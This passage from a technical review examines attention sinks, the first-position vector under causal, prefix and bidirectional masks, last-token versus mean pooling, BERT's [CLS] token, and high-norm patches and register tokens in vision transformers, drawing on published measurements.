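The rotation also shifted some attention from the sinks to the audio and video tokens. Yoo and colleagues conclude that heads attend to the sink partly to obtain its direction, and need to do so less when the outputs already contain that direction. This is plausible, but changing the outputs of one layer also changes the queries in later layers, which could itself reduce attention to the sink.

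The gains are also small, at less than one percentage point, and the procedure does not always rotate an output towards v0. If an output points partly away from v0, adding its component along v0 turns it further away. Yoo and colleagues' final method avoids this by leaving such outputs unchanged, but it also relaxes the causal mask for the sink, so its results do not isolate the effect of rotation.

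In their tests, removing individual heads with similar attention to the sink had opposite effects on accuracy, which fits the idea that some sinks do more than absorb weight. The sinks with value vectors of ordinary length that Fesser and colleagues found in DINOv2 Giant also fit this idea. A constant vector can affect later layers. But if neither a nor v0 varies, the vector carries no information about the text, and the model could in principle replace it with a learned bias.

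### Catch, tag and release

A shared vector becomes informative if only some tokens receive it. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that sinks mark groups of tokens in this way. When certain tokens attend to a sink, the head tags them by adding the sink's value vector to each. The tag stays in the residual stream, where later heads can use it to identify those tokens.

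Zhang and colleagues show how this could work with a two-layer causal model that averages the numbers after a separator. Each token has two entries, a number and a tag. In the example below, the separator's strength is set to 100, and the model has to average 2 and 4.

| Token | Initial vector | After the first layer | Weight in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
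| Separator | (0, −100) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 99) | ½ |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 99) | ½ |

In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. The 2 and the 4 each have a score of 100 with the separator and much lower scores with the numbers, so they attend almost entirely to the separator. Its value vector, (0, 100), raises their second entries from −1 to 99. The 5 and the 1 come before the separator and cannot attend to it, so their second entries don't get this increase. In the second layer, the last token attends only to tokens with a large second entry and averages their first entries to get 3.

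The theorem proves that a model with these weights computes the correct average as the separator's strength grows without limit. This shows that the mechanism is sufficient for averaging, but not that it is necessary, although Zhang and colleagues write that simple tasks such as averaging require it. Other weights might solve the task without a sink.

In one layer 3 head of Phi-3 Medium, a trained language model, later tokens attended to two different sinks. When the researchers projected the attention output onto its main directions of variation, the tokens formed groups according to the sink they attended to. Similar groups were still visible in layer 17. This shows that the tags can persist, but not that later heads use them.

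They tried to test the effect on performance by compressing the model. Two common methods that removed half of the weights also removed some of the sinks, while a third method preserved them. On the knowledge test MMLU, the three compressed models scored similarly when the prompt contained no worked examples, but the model that kept its sinks had a growing advantage as the number of examples rose to five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tags help a model separate one example from the next. But the compression methods differ in what else they preserve, so the sinks may not explain the advantage.

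A later version, *Attention Sinks* (2025), adds stronger evidence on both points. It reports that the tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true, and that the mechanism emerges when a model is trained on a minimal problem that it can solve. Finding information in a tag does not show that the model uses it.

Zhang and colleagues apply their account mainly to sinks that appear later in the text and depend on the prompt. For the first token, they suggest that the existing explanations, a bias or a way to switch heads off, are probably correct. The causal mask gives a reason for this distinction. Only tokens after a separator can attend to it, so its tag can divide the text into parts. Every token can attend to the first position, and if they all do so equally, they all get the same tag. The first position can distinguish between tokens only if some attend to it more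 than others, and that difference is again a signal carried by a.

### Reference frames

*What are you sinking?* makes a broader claim about the role of sinks. It proposes that a transformer needs fixed points in its vector space to relate tokens to one another consistently, much as a map needs an origin and axes. In this account, attention sinks provide those points. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, who wrote the paper, distinguish three arrangements:

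| Reference frame | Models | Tokens that act as references |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | The BOS token |
| Distributed | Qwen2.5, Phi-2 | Several tokens, including commas |
| Bidirectional | BERT, XLM-RoBERTa | The tokens at the start and the end |

The measurements do show differences between these models. The researchers found 120 heads in Llama 3.2 3B that specialise in one token, always the first. Qwen2.5 7B had only seven such heads, and the comma accounted for about two thirds of the specialisation. In XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder like BERT, 77 heads specialised in the tokens at the boundaries of the text.

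The explanation for these differences is less convincing. The paper attributes the central role of BOS in Llama to its rotary position encoding, arguing that the first position has a computational advantage because its rotation angle is zero. But rotation affects the score between two tokens only through the difference between their angles. Adding the same angle at every position would leave all the scores unchanged, even though the first position's angle would no longer be zero. An angle of zero is therefore not an advantage in itself. Gu and colleagues also found sinks in a model without position encoding.

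The paper also describes BOS as an intermediate point through which a model can compare two words, such as "mouse" and "cat". In a causal model, no information about "cat" can reach "mouse" through BOS, because BOS cannot attend to either word. Each word can receive v0 scaled by its attention weight on BOS, and later layers could compare those weights, but the paper does not test whether they do.

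The most relevant measurement compares the direction of the reference token's value vector, v0, with the direction of the change that attention makes to other tokens. For Llama 3.2 3B, the reported cosine similarity is 0.97 in the first layer, 0.51 in the middle and 0.50 at the end. The first value suggests that v0 largely determines the direction of the change in that layer, as one would expect if the reference token adds a constant vector to the others. The later values are harder to interpret because Qwen2.5 7B has values of exactly 0.5000 in its middle and last layers, which would be an unlikely coincidence for an ordinary cosine. If the researchers rescaled the measure to run from 0 to 1, a value of 0.5 would mean no alignment.

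Ruscio and colleagues also examined training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, and report that reference structures emerge in the earliest steps, well before task performance begins to converge. This timing is consistent with these structures having a basic role in organising the model's vectors. It is equally consistent with the no-op reading, because heads that are not yet useful also benefit from a way to avoid adding noise. Most of the paper's evidence is similarly ambiguous because it comes from observing attention in trained models, without changing v0 to find out what depends on it.

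Fu and colleagues' experiment on two Qwen3 models comes closer to such a test. If the models relied on v0 as an origin in the heads that attend heavily to the first position, setting it to zero in those heads should have seriously hurt performance, but it had almost no effect. The smaller model's scores fell only when the researchers made this change in every head, so any important reference signal from v0 in that model probably comes from heads that attend to the first position less.

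## What the first position can know under each attention mask

The experiments on v0 do not fully separate the no-op reading from the reference reading. The summary reading is easier to check. It requires the first position to have collected information from the rest of the text, which a causal mask prevents. This follows from the transformer's design, so no experiment is needed to show it.

### The proof for a causal mask

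Under a causal mask, the vector at position zero after l layers, x₀(l), depends only on the token at position zero for every l. This follows by induction, since it is true of the input and each layer preserves it.

At the input, x₀(0) is the embedding of the first token, plus a position vector in models such as GPT-2. Neither depends on the rest of the text.

Now suppose that the claim holds after l layers. The next layer does the following at position zero:

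1. It normalises x₀(l), using only the entries of that vector. Call the result n.
2. Each head h computes a query, a key and a value from n. The mask permits a single score, s(0, 0), and the softmax turns it into exp s(0, 0) / exp s(0, 0) = 1. The head's output is therefore its own value vector, V_h n.
3. The layer multiplies each head's output by that head's output matrix O_h and adds the results to the stream, which gives y = x₀(l) + Σ_h O_h V_h n.
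4. The feed-forward network F, including its own normalisation, processes y and adds its output, so x₀(l+1) = y + F(y).

Every step uses only x₀(l) and the model's fixed weights. The claim therefore also holds after l + 1 layers, which completes the induction.

Under a causal mask, each attention head adds a vector computed from the first token alone to that token's representation. The representation therefore changes from layer to layer without receiving anything from the other tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) loosely describes the first token as one that attention never updates.

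The same argument shows that the vector at position i depends only on tokens 0 to i. Pustovit (2026) uses this in *Knowledge Packs* to process reference texts before knowing the question. Pustovit stored the texts' keys and values, added the question later, and compared the answers with those from processing the texts and question together. The two methods gave identical outputs across 500 questions with Qwen3 8B and 200 with Llama 3.1 8B.

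### A vector that the model can compute once

If every input starts with a BOS token, x₀(l) is the same for every input, and so are the first key and v0 in every head. A server can compute them once and reuse them, and according to *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026), production servers already do this for any beginning that several requests share. In Qwen3 4B, the stored keys and values for about 3,800 tokens take 557 megabytes, or roughly 147 kilobytes per token. In a model of that size with a BOS token, everything later positions could read from BOS would fit in a file of about 147 kilobytes, which could be written before the model receives any text.

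Without a BOS token, x₀ encodes only which token came first. A text that begins with "The" gives the same vector whether it is about cats or tax law. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows at most 128,000 vectors at position zero, or about 17 bits of information. The Llama models discard most of this information within two layers. Chat models often have a constant first token even without BOS, because their chat format begins with a fixed marker.

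In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect 17 properties of a text, such as academic tone or toxicity, from the hidden vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a text with the property above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers scored 0.502 on average when they used the first token and 0.764 when they used the last.

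The proof predicts this result, but another result in the same benchmark does not fit. A method labelled "CLS" is also defined as the vector of the BOS token, yet it scored 0.663, which a constant vector cannot produce. The two methods may have read different tokens in practice. For example, "CLS" may have read the first word of each text, which would reveal a little about the text's tone.

### Leaks through rounding

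The proof assumes that the mask applies in every layer and that no other operation mixes positions. Some fast, low-precision arithmetic violates the second assumption. In *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future*, Patel, Jain and Bhalla (2026) examined an eight-bit format called MXFP8, in which the value vectors of 32 consecutive tokens share scaling factors. The largest number in a group determines how coarsely the hardware rounds the others. In one of their examples, the format keeps a visible token's value of about one millionth when the other values in its group are zero, but rounds it to zero when a later, masked token has a value of 1.

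Position zero shares its group with positions 1 to 31, so those tokens could affect the rounding of v0 in the same way. To measure such effects, Patel and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B's predictions with and without the later tokens. On texts of about 32,000 tokens, the most likely next token differed in 0.416 percent of cases with the uncorrected eight-bit version, 0.021 percent with their corrected version, and 0.015 percent with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. These rounding errors are an exception to the proof, but they are unlikely to carry a summary of the text.

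### Why a constant vector can still matter

Later tokens can attend heavily to a vector that contains no information about the text because a constant can be important to a computation, as the learned biases in most neural networks are. *IntactKV* (2024) gives an example from model compression, where developers store a model's numbers with fewer bits. It computes the keys and values of the BOS token once with the original model and uses them in the compressed one. Keeping the keys and values of BOS and other delimiters exact reduced the compression error more than keeping those of other tokens exact.

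This result does not support the reference reading over the no-op reading, because a distorted v0 might no longer be close to zero, and a distorted key would change a in every head that attends to the first position.

Removing the BOS token also affects predictions later in the text. Peng and colleagues measured the loss on texts of up to 64 tokens, leaving out the prediction made at BOS itself. Without BOS, Llama 3.1 8B's loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79, while Mistral 7B's fell from 2.44 to 2.39. The constant token therefore helps Llama at least, perhaps partly by signaling that the text starts there and not in the middle of a document.

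Training can also make the first position more useful to later ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) expresses a causal model's output at each position as a function of the tokens so far and the parameters used at all positions so far. The computation at position zero therefore contributes to every later prediction, and training can adjust it to reduce errors in those predictions. As a result, v0 may reflect what is useful for texts in general, though it contains nothing about the current text.

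The proof rules out the summary reading for the first position of a causal model, whatever the model's size, its training or the value of a. It does not rule out the other two readings or limit what a itself can convey. It also does not apply to sinks later in the text, or to a model whose developers fill the first position with a vector that another network computed from the input.

### Bidirectional and prefix masks

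With bidirectional attention, position zero gives every token j in the input a weight w(0, j) greater than zero, instead of giving itself a weight of 1. If token j's value vector changes while the weights stay the same, a head's output at position zero shifts by w(0, j) times the change. One layer is therefore enough for the first position to depend on every token, except for any information the value matrix discards.

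Even if the first position's vector depends on the other tokens, it may not summarize them well. Some attention weights may be tiny, and how later layers use the weighted averages depends on training.

A prefix mask lies between the two cases, with bidirectional attention within the first p tokens and causal attention after them. Position i may attend to position j if j ≤ i or if both are in the prefix. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 models, argues that a causal mask unnecessarily limits the model's representation of an input when the whole input is available from the start.

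The same induction applies to the whole prefix. Prefix tokens attend only within the prefix, so after any number of layers their vectors depend only on the first p tokens. The example below uses one head with equal scores and single numbers as values: 0 for a start token, 1 for "the", 5 for "cat" and 2 for "slept". The last column replaces "cat" with "dog", which has a value of 9.

| Mask | Positions that position 0 attends to | Output at position 0 with "cat" | Output at position 0 with "dog" |
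|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix of two tokens | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prefix of three tokens | 0 to 2 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Bidirectional | 0 to 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

If the prefix covers the whole input, the model closely resembles BERT, as the T5 paper points out. For example, it can process two sentences with full visibility and then write "entailment" if the first implies the second. The first position could hold a summary, but the design does not require it to, because the model does not read its answer from that position.

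A partly bidirectional mask lets the first position attend to later tokens only if the bidirectional part includes the start of the input. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) uses a causal prompt followed by a bidirectional region in which the model fills in its answer, so the first position attends only to itself.

Letting early positions attend to later tokens in the prompt does not reliably improve a model. *Bitune* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which prefix models outperformed purely causal ones. *CodeGen2* (2023) found the two about equal at writing code for most of training and calls the benefit questionable. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), which plans the synthesis of chemical compounds, the causal model did better. With the simplest prompt, its ten best suggestions included the correct route in 42.5 percent of cases, compared with 29.4 percent for the prefix model. But these comparisons change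 the mask for the whole prompt, so they provide little evidence about the first position.

### Reading the whole input from the last position

In a causal model, only the last position can receive information from every token. OpenAI used this in its first GPT, released in 2018. For classification, it added a learned "extract" token to the end of each input and passed that token's final vector to the classifier. BERT, released a few months later, puts [CLS] at the start, which works only because its attention is bidirectional.

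Developers now use the same method to build embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for comparison with other texts. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, reports that embedding models based on causal language models most often use the last token's vector, a method called last-token pooling. The last token is often a special one that marks the end of the text. The main alternative, mean pooling, averages the vectors of all tokens.

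Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, compared these methods on two sets of patents and also tried a learned [CLS] token at the start of the input. They used Llama 3.2 3B, freezing its original weights and training a small number of added ones. *M3DR* (2025) compared last-token and mean pooling in a Gemma 3-based model that searches for document pages.

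| Source and task | Start token | Last token | Mean of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney, one label per patent (F1) | 0.301 | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney, several labels per patent (F1) | 0.000 | 0.866 | 0.851 |
| Agarwal, properties of a text (ranking probability) | 0.502 | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| *M3DR*, document search (NDCG@5, a ranking score) | not tested | 49.31 | 35.85 |

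The causal mask provides a simpler explanation for the [CLS] token's failure than the one Yousefiramandi and Cooney suggest, which is that a new token could not accumulate useful information in a frozen model within the available training time. Because of the mask, the [CLS] vector was the same for every patent, so the classifier had to give every patent the same answer. This implies that more training would not have helped. In the task with one label per patent, the classifier's score would be the share of patents with the predicted label, and 0.301 is a plausible share with five labels. In the other task, the classifier assigned a label only if its estimated probability exceeded 0.5. If no label applies to more than half of the patents, the best constant answer under that rule is no labels, which scores exactly zero.

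The last token can attend to the whole text, but its vector is not always the best representation of it. Lee points out that the last token has to compress more tokens than any other position into a vector of the same size. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that last-token embeddings became much worse as texts grew longer, while mean pooling was more stable. *Causal2Vec* (2025) notes that the end token's vector depends heavily on the tokens just before it, which can distort the embedding of a long text.

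Training also affects which pooling method works better. In *Text2Token* (2025), the paper's own embedding model did better with last-token pooling, while LLM2Vec, a method that makes a language model's attention bidirectional, worked better with mean pooling. The best method can also vary by task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for the environmental task, but taking the largest value across all tokens worked best for the other two.

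### Summaries at punctuation

A causal model can also gather information at positions within the text. A full stop can attend to the whole sentence before it, and every later token can attend to the full stop. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) measured how well one can reconstruct the preceding text in Wikipedia passages from a single token's vectors. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and was among the worst from nouns. The pattern held across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

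This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model uses such information by setting token vectors to zero while the model answered questions. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, performance stayed high when almost all tokens except full stops and question marks were set to zero, but collapsed when only the full stops and question marks were. Position may explain part of this effect, since a question mark usually comes near the end of a question and so has access to nearly all of it.

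Other models relied on punctuation much less. In DeepSeek, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers and necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers, but it was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer. A causal model can therefore learn to gather information at punctuation, but this is not a general rule.

These results also mean that a sink's position matters. A head that attends heavily to a full stop in the middle of a text may be retrieving a summary of the preceding sentence, and only testing that token's value vector can show whether it is. Under a causal mask, the first position can't hold such a summary because it can't attend to any other token.

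### The causal counterpart of [CLS]

In a causal model, the last position is the counterpart of [CLS] for classifying a text from a single vector. BERT's [CLS] can both collect information from every other token and pass what it has collected back to them, which no position in a causal model can do. Counting from 0, position i in a text of n tokens can receive information from the i positions before it and send it to the n − 1 − i positions after it. With 100 tokens, the first position can send to 99 others but receive from none, and the last can receive from 99 but send to none. In an encoder with full attention, every position can receive from and send to all 99 others.

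A full stop partway through the text therefore comes closest to a hub, but it can only gather information from the text before it. Once the model generates another token, that token can attend to the position that was previously last. That position's vector doesn't change, so it contains no information from the tokens that follow.

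## Whether the [CLS] token of an encoder holds a summary

An encoder's attention allows [CLS] to collect information and pass it on, but a trained encoder does not necessarily use it for either. In BERT, researchers have measured attention to and from [CLS] and tried to make its vector more useful. In vision transformers, they have also tested what heavily attended tokens contain and what changes when other tokens can no longer attend to [CLS].

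### Attention to and from [CLS] in BERT

Clark and colleagues found that heads in BERT's early layers often attend to [CLS], heads in the middle layers to the separator, and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. BERT may treat [CLS] and the separator differently from other tokens because both appear in every input and training never masks them.

Heads therefore attend most to [CLS] when the fewest layers have been able to add information to it. In the first layer, position zero holds the sum of three learned vectors: one for the [CLS] token, one for its position and one for the first text segment. These vectors are the same for every input, so v0 is constant in each first-layer head, as it would be under a causal mask. A first-layer head cannot get a summary from [CLS], even if a is close to 1. From the second layer on, v0 can vary with the text.

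In most layers, attention from [CLS] is about as broad as attention from other tokens. It becomes unusually broad only in the last layer, where its entropy is 3.89 nats. But [CLS] may still collect a lot of information about the text in earlier layers. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no word gets more than about 10 percent, and their output is roughly an average of the whole passage. If [CLS] attends like other tokens in those heads, it receives this average early on, like every other token.

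### Attention from [CLS] after fine-tuning

These measurements come from BERT before fine-tuning. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on seven of the GLUE tasks. After fine-tuning on each task, early layers still attended to [CLS] and later layers to the separator.

In the final layer, whose output the classifier uses, [CLS] attended most to the separator on four of the seven tasks and to punctuation on the other three. A head can favor one token in this way and still have the broad attention that Clark and colleagues measured. If it puts 20 percent of its weight on the separator and spreads the rest evenly over 127 other tokens, the entropy is still 4.38 nats. If attention to the separator is a no-op, the weight placed there adds little to [CLS], so the information for the classifier must come from the remaining weight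 or from earlier layers.

Kovaleva and colleagues also compared three versions of the model. The table gives accuracy in percent on three of the tasks.

| Task | Pre-trained only | Fine-tuned from random weights | Pre-trained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable (SST-2) | 49.1 | 80.5 | 92.0 |
| Whether one sentence implies another, three answers (MNLI) | 31.7 | 61.0 | 78.6 |
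| Whether one sentence implies another, two answers (RTE) | 52.7 | 52.7 | 64.6 |

The pre-trained model does no better than guessing, but an untrained classification matrix would give such scores whatever the [CLS] vector contained. The middle column shows that, on film reviews, training on the task alone was enough to make a model with random starting weights collect useful information at [CLS].

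On every task but one, fine-tuning changed attention most in the last two layers. The attention learned in earlier layers sometimes mattered little. When Kovaleva and colleagues gave every token equal weight in all 12 heads of the first layer, accuracy on RTE rose by 3.2 points. RTE is a small dataset, so part of the gain may be chance. On QNLI and MNLI, the same kind of change lowered accuracy by up to 0.2 points. Still, the RTE result suggests that a fine-tuned BERT can do without its early attention to [CLS].

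### Training the late layers to use [CLS]

Gao and Callan (2021), in *Condenser*, concluded from Clark and colleagues' measurements that [CLS] is "dormant" in many of BERT's middle layers. In those layers it attends like an ordinary token and other tokens hardly attend to it. It starts to attend broadly only in the last layer. "Dormant" may be too strong, since a token that attends like the others still takes in some context. But Gao and Callan were interested in search, where a model turns each query and passage into a vector and compares the vectors. They argued that [CLS] should collect information throughout the model if its vector is to represent a whole passage.

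Their solution changes the pre-training. They split a 12-layer encoder into six early and six late layers, and added a small extra network, the head, to predict masked words. (This head is a stack of transformer layers, not an attention head.) *Unsupervised Corpus Aware Language Model Pre-training for Dense Passage Retrieval* (2021), which extends the method, gives the head's input in a form that amounts to

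output = Head([CLS] after layer 12, other tokens after layer 6)

The other tokens' vectors skip the late layers, so those layers can affect the head's predictions only through [CLS]. For example, if the late layers identify Queen Victoria as the subject of a passage, the head can use that information to predict a masked word only if the [CLS] vector contains it. Training on masked-word prediction therefore pushes the late layers to collect such information at [CLS]. Developers remove the head before fine-tuning, which leaves an encoder with the same layers and attention mask as BERT.

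Standard pre-training does not require [CLS] to summarize the input, since only next-sentence prediction uses the final [CLS] vector and that task may need little information. If Gao and Callan are right, [CLS] gathers information only in BERT's later layers because nothing in the training favors gathering it earlier.

### [CLS] compared with other vectors

Mean pooling, which averages the tokens' final vectors, is an alternative to [CLS] in encoders too. Before fine-tuning, the average likely has an advantage over [CLS] because many different words contribute to it and the masked-word task trains their final vectors directly.

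After fine-tuning, the choice of token seems to matter less. *MaxPoolBERT* (Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling, 2025) cites earlier findings that classifiers lose little accuracy when they use another token's final vector instead of that of [CLS], and that the tokens' final vectors are very similar. This evidence suggests that repeated attention has spread similar information to all the tokens, so [CLS] isn't the only one that describes the whole sentence.

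Behrendt and colleagues tested whether the final [CLS] vector leaves out anything useful. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT on nine GLUE tasks and gave the classifier four different inputs. "Largest values" in the table means they kept the largest number for each entry across the vectors from the last three layers.

| Input to the classifier | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Final [CLS] vector | 79.63 |
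| Largest values of [CLS] | 80.02 |
| [CLS] after one more attention layer over all final tokens | 80.70 |
| Largest values of every token, then one more attention layer for [CLS] | 80.88 |

If the final [CLS] vector already held everything relevant, looking at the tokens again should not help. The best version gained 1.25 points, all from four tasks with fewer than 9,000 training examples each. On the other five tasks combined, it did slightly worse than the standard method. The largest gain was 5.6 points on WNLI, which has only 634 training examples. The standard method's scores on that task had a standard deviation of about 5.9 points between runs. Fine-tuning seems to put what the classifier needs into [CLS] when there is plenty of training data, but some of it may remain in other tokens when there is little.

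### High-norm patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Many of these models also have a [CLS] token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, a family of models that learns from images without labels. In the largest model, about 2 percent of the patches had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These are called high-norm patches, since a vector's norm is its length.

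High-norm patches usually appeared in parts of the image that resembled their surroundings, such as a plain background, yet [CLS] attended heavily to them. They first stood out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Darcet and colleagues examined six model sizes and found these patches only in the three largest.

To find out what these patches contained, the researchers picked one patch at random from each image, either high-norm or ordinary, and trained a linear classifier to predict the subject of the image from that patch's final vector. They did the same with [CLS]. The table shows accuracy in percent.

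| Dataset | [CLS] | High-norm patch | Ordinary patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, general objects | 86.0 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Aircraft | 87.3 | 79.1 | 17.1 |
| Cars | 91.5 | 85.2 | 10.8 |
| Birds | 91.3 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Pets | 96.9 | 94.1 | 47.8 |

A patch of empty sky can thus be enough to identify an aircraft elsewhere in the picture. High-norm patches also held less information about their own position and pixels. A classifier could identify a patch's position 41.7 percent of the time from an ordinary patch but only 22.8 percent from a high-norm one, whose pixels were also harder to reconstruct. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model detects patches with little useful content and reuses them to store and process information about the whole image.

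This is much better evidence for a summary than attention weights alone, though it doesn't apply equally to all models. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on several models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), counting the longest 2 percent of patch vectors in each as high-norm.

| Model | [CLS] or average, % | High-norm patch, % | Ordinary patch, % |
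|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 81.6 | 68.3 | 50.0 |
| DINOv2, small | 74.8 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| DeiT3, medium | 81.1 | 79.0 | 69.2 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 75.8 | 69.5 | 59.2 |
| Swin, small | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| PVT-b2 | 80.9 | 63.5 | 69.3 |

PVT and Swin have no [CLS] token, so the first column gives the result for the average of their patches. The small DINOv2 model has no real outliers, which explains why its two kinds of patch score about the same. In PVT, which lowers the resolution of the image in stages, the longest vectors were worse for classification than ordinary ones, so a long vector is not a reliable sign of a summary.

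DeiT3 and OpenCLIP had clear outliers at much smaller sizes than those where Darcet and colleagues found them in DINOv2, so model size is not the only cause. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that [CLS] in the large DINOv2 model sometimes attended heavily to a patch whose vector was not unusually long.

### Register tokens

Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input to give the model somewhere else to store this information. The registers have no image content, and the model discards them at the end. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared and the registers had the long vectors instead.

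A classifier identified aircraft with 73.3 percent accuracy from a high-norm patch in a DINOv2 model without registers, and with 71.1 percent accuracy from the register in a model with one. Accuracy from [CLS] was similar in the two models, at 84.6 and 85.2 percent respectively. No part of the training required the register to describe the image, so the model must have learned to put global information there because this helped it produce better [CLS] or patch vectors.

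The registers' content largely overlaps with that of [CLS]. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on [CLS] and the average patch, then added four registers. Accuracy changed from 82.28 to 82.12 percent in the small DINOv2 model, from 85.07 to 84.92 in the base model and from 86.62 to 86.74 in the large one.

Registers helped with tasks that depend on individual patches. Using DINOv2, a method for finding objects without labels located them correctly in 35.3 percent of one dataset's images without registers and 55.4 percent with them. But Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that removing the long vectors does not stop global information from spreading into the background. In their test, the patch whose final vector was most similar to [CLS] lay inside a box around the main object in 42.7 percent of images for a standard vision transformer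 and 41.5 percent for one with registers. The figure was 68.4 percent for ResNet, a network without attention, using the average of all positions in place of [CLS].

Shi and colleagues then deleted patches from the input image. Removing the half whose vectors had been most similar to [CLS] did not harm classification, but removing the least similar patches sharply reduced accuracy. Classification therefore mostly did not need the image content of the patches most similar to [CLS], and what their vectors shared with [CLS] must have come from other parts of the image.

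They blame training that scores only the image as a whole and attention that lets any two patches exchange information. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a small model, the most similar patch lay on the object in 59.8 percent of images, up from 50.1 percent. Accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 percent, so the exchange of information between distant patches was also useful.

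### How large DINOv2 models form the [CLS] vector

Researchers often display the last layer's attention from [CLS] as a map of which parts of an image the model used. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested the assumption behind these maps, which is that the final [CLS] vector is mainly an average of the patches. In the last layer's attention step, the new vector is in fact a sum of several parts:

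new [CLS] = weighted patch values + weighted register values + weighted [CLS] value + previous [CLS] vector

The map shows only the weights in the first part. Lappe and Giese first studied the four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the two smaller models, [CLS] attended mainly to patches, while in the two larger models it put more of its attention on the registers. In the largest model, the split varied greatly from image to image.

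To measure how much the patches and the registers each contribute, they also set the weights on one or the other to zero in the last layer. They compared the resulting [CLS] output with the unaltered one by checking whether the same pairs of images were similar in both. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the unaltered output almost perfectly. In the largest model, the patches reproduced it poorly, and the registers alone came closer. For one image, the patch contribution and the total output had a cosine similarity of −0.009, which means they were nearly perpendicular.

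The registers must have got their information about the image from the patches in earlier layers. The last layer's attention map doesn't show this indirect route, so a clean map can still mislead readers about how the model arrived at its description of the image.

The longest register vectors in the largest model had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images. A few huge entries cause this high similarity, and they can hide differences in the other entries that might describe the image. For example, suppose a register holds (1000, 10, −20) for one image and (1000, −20, 10) for another. The cosine similarity is 0.999. If the learned constants in the next normalisation shrink the first entry a thousandfold relative to the others, the vectors become (1, 10, −20) and (1, −20, 10), with a cosine similarity of −0.80.

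Lappe and Giese found that the normalisation in DINOv2 does scale down the largest entries in this way, so a nearly constant hidden vector is weak evidence against a summary in an encoder. This objection doesn't apply to the first position in Llama 2, because the causal mask prevents the vector there from depending on later text.

In models without registers, [CLS] can partly fill their role. For the three smaller sizes, the [CLS] vector changed sharply in the last layer as it incorporated information from the patches, much as Gao and Callan suppose for BERT. In the largest model, the vector approached its final form gradually, and the previous [CLS] vector contributed far more to the last layer's result than the patches did. So the layer at which [CLS] becomes a summary differs even between models with the same design and training method. Lappe and Giese suspect that the largest model has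 enough capacity to solve its training task before the last layer.

### Registers added without training

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced high-norm patches to a small number of neurons. In the base model of OpenCLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer's feed-forward network were consistently very active at these patches. The large DINOv2 model had a similar group of fewer than 25 in layer 17.

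The researchers used such neurons to add a register to a finished model:

1. They add one token to the input, with every entry set to zero.
2. At each selected neuron, they find the highest activation among all tokens and copy it to the new token.
3. They set that neuron's activation to zero at every other token.

The long vector then develops in the new token instead of in the patches. Adding the token to the large DINOv2 model raised the share of images with correctly located objects from 32.2 to 53.8 percent on one dataset, close to the 56.2 percent of a model trained with registers. The table compares how well a linear classifier could identify the object in an ImageNet picture from different tokens of that model.

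| Token | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| [CLS] | 85.6 |
| High-norm patch | 84.5 |
| Register added without training | 84.5 |
| Trained register | 83.1 |
| Patch at the centre of the image | 73.3 |

The added token has no content of its own at the input. Its information about the image must have come through attention, apart from the few activations that the researchers copied to it.

Jiang and colleagues used the same method to hide parts of an image. An attacker can make some vision models misclassify an object by writing a misleading word on it. Moving the high activations to the patches that contain the word reduced the attack's success rate on CLIP from 50.5 to 7.5 percent. This supports Darcet and colleagues' finding that high-norm patches lose their local content.

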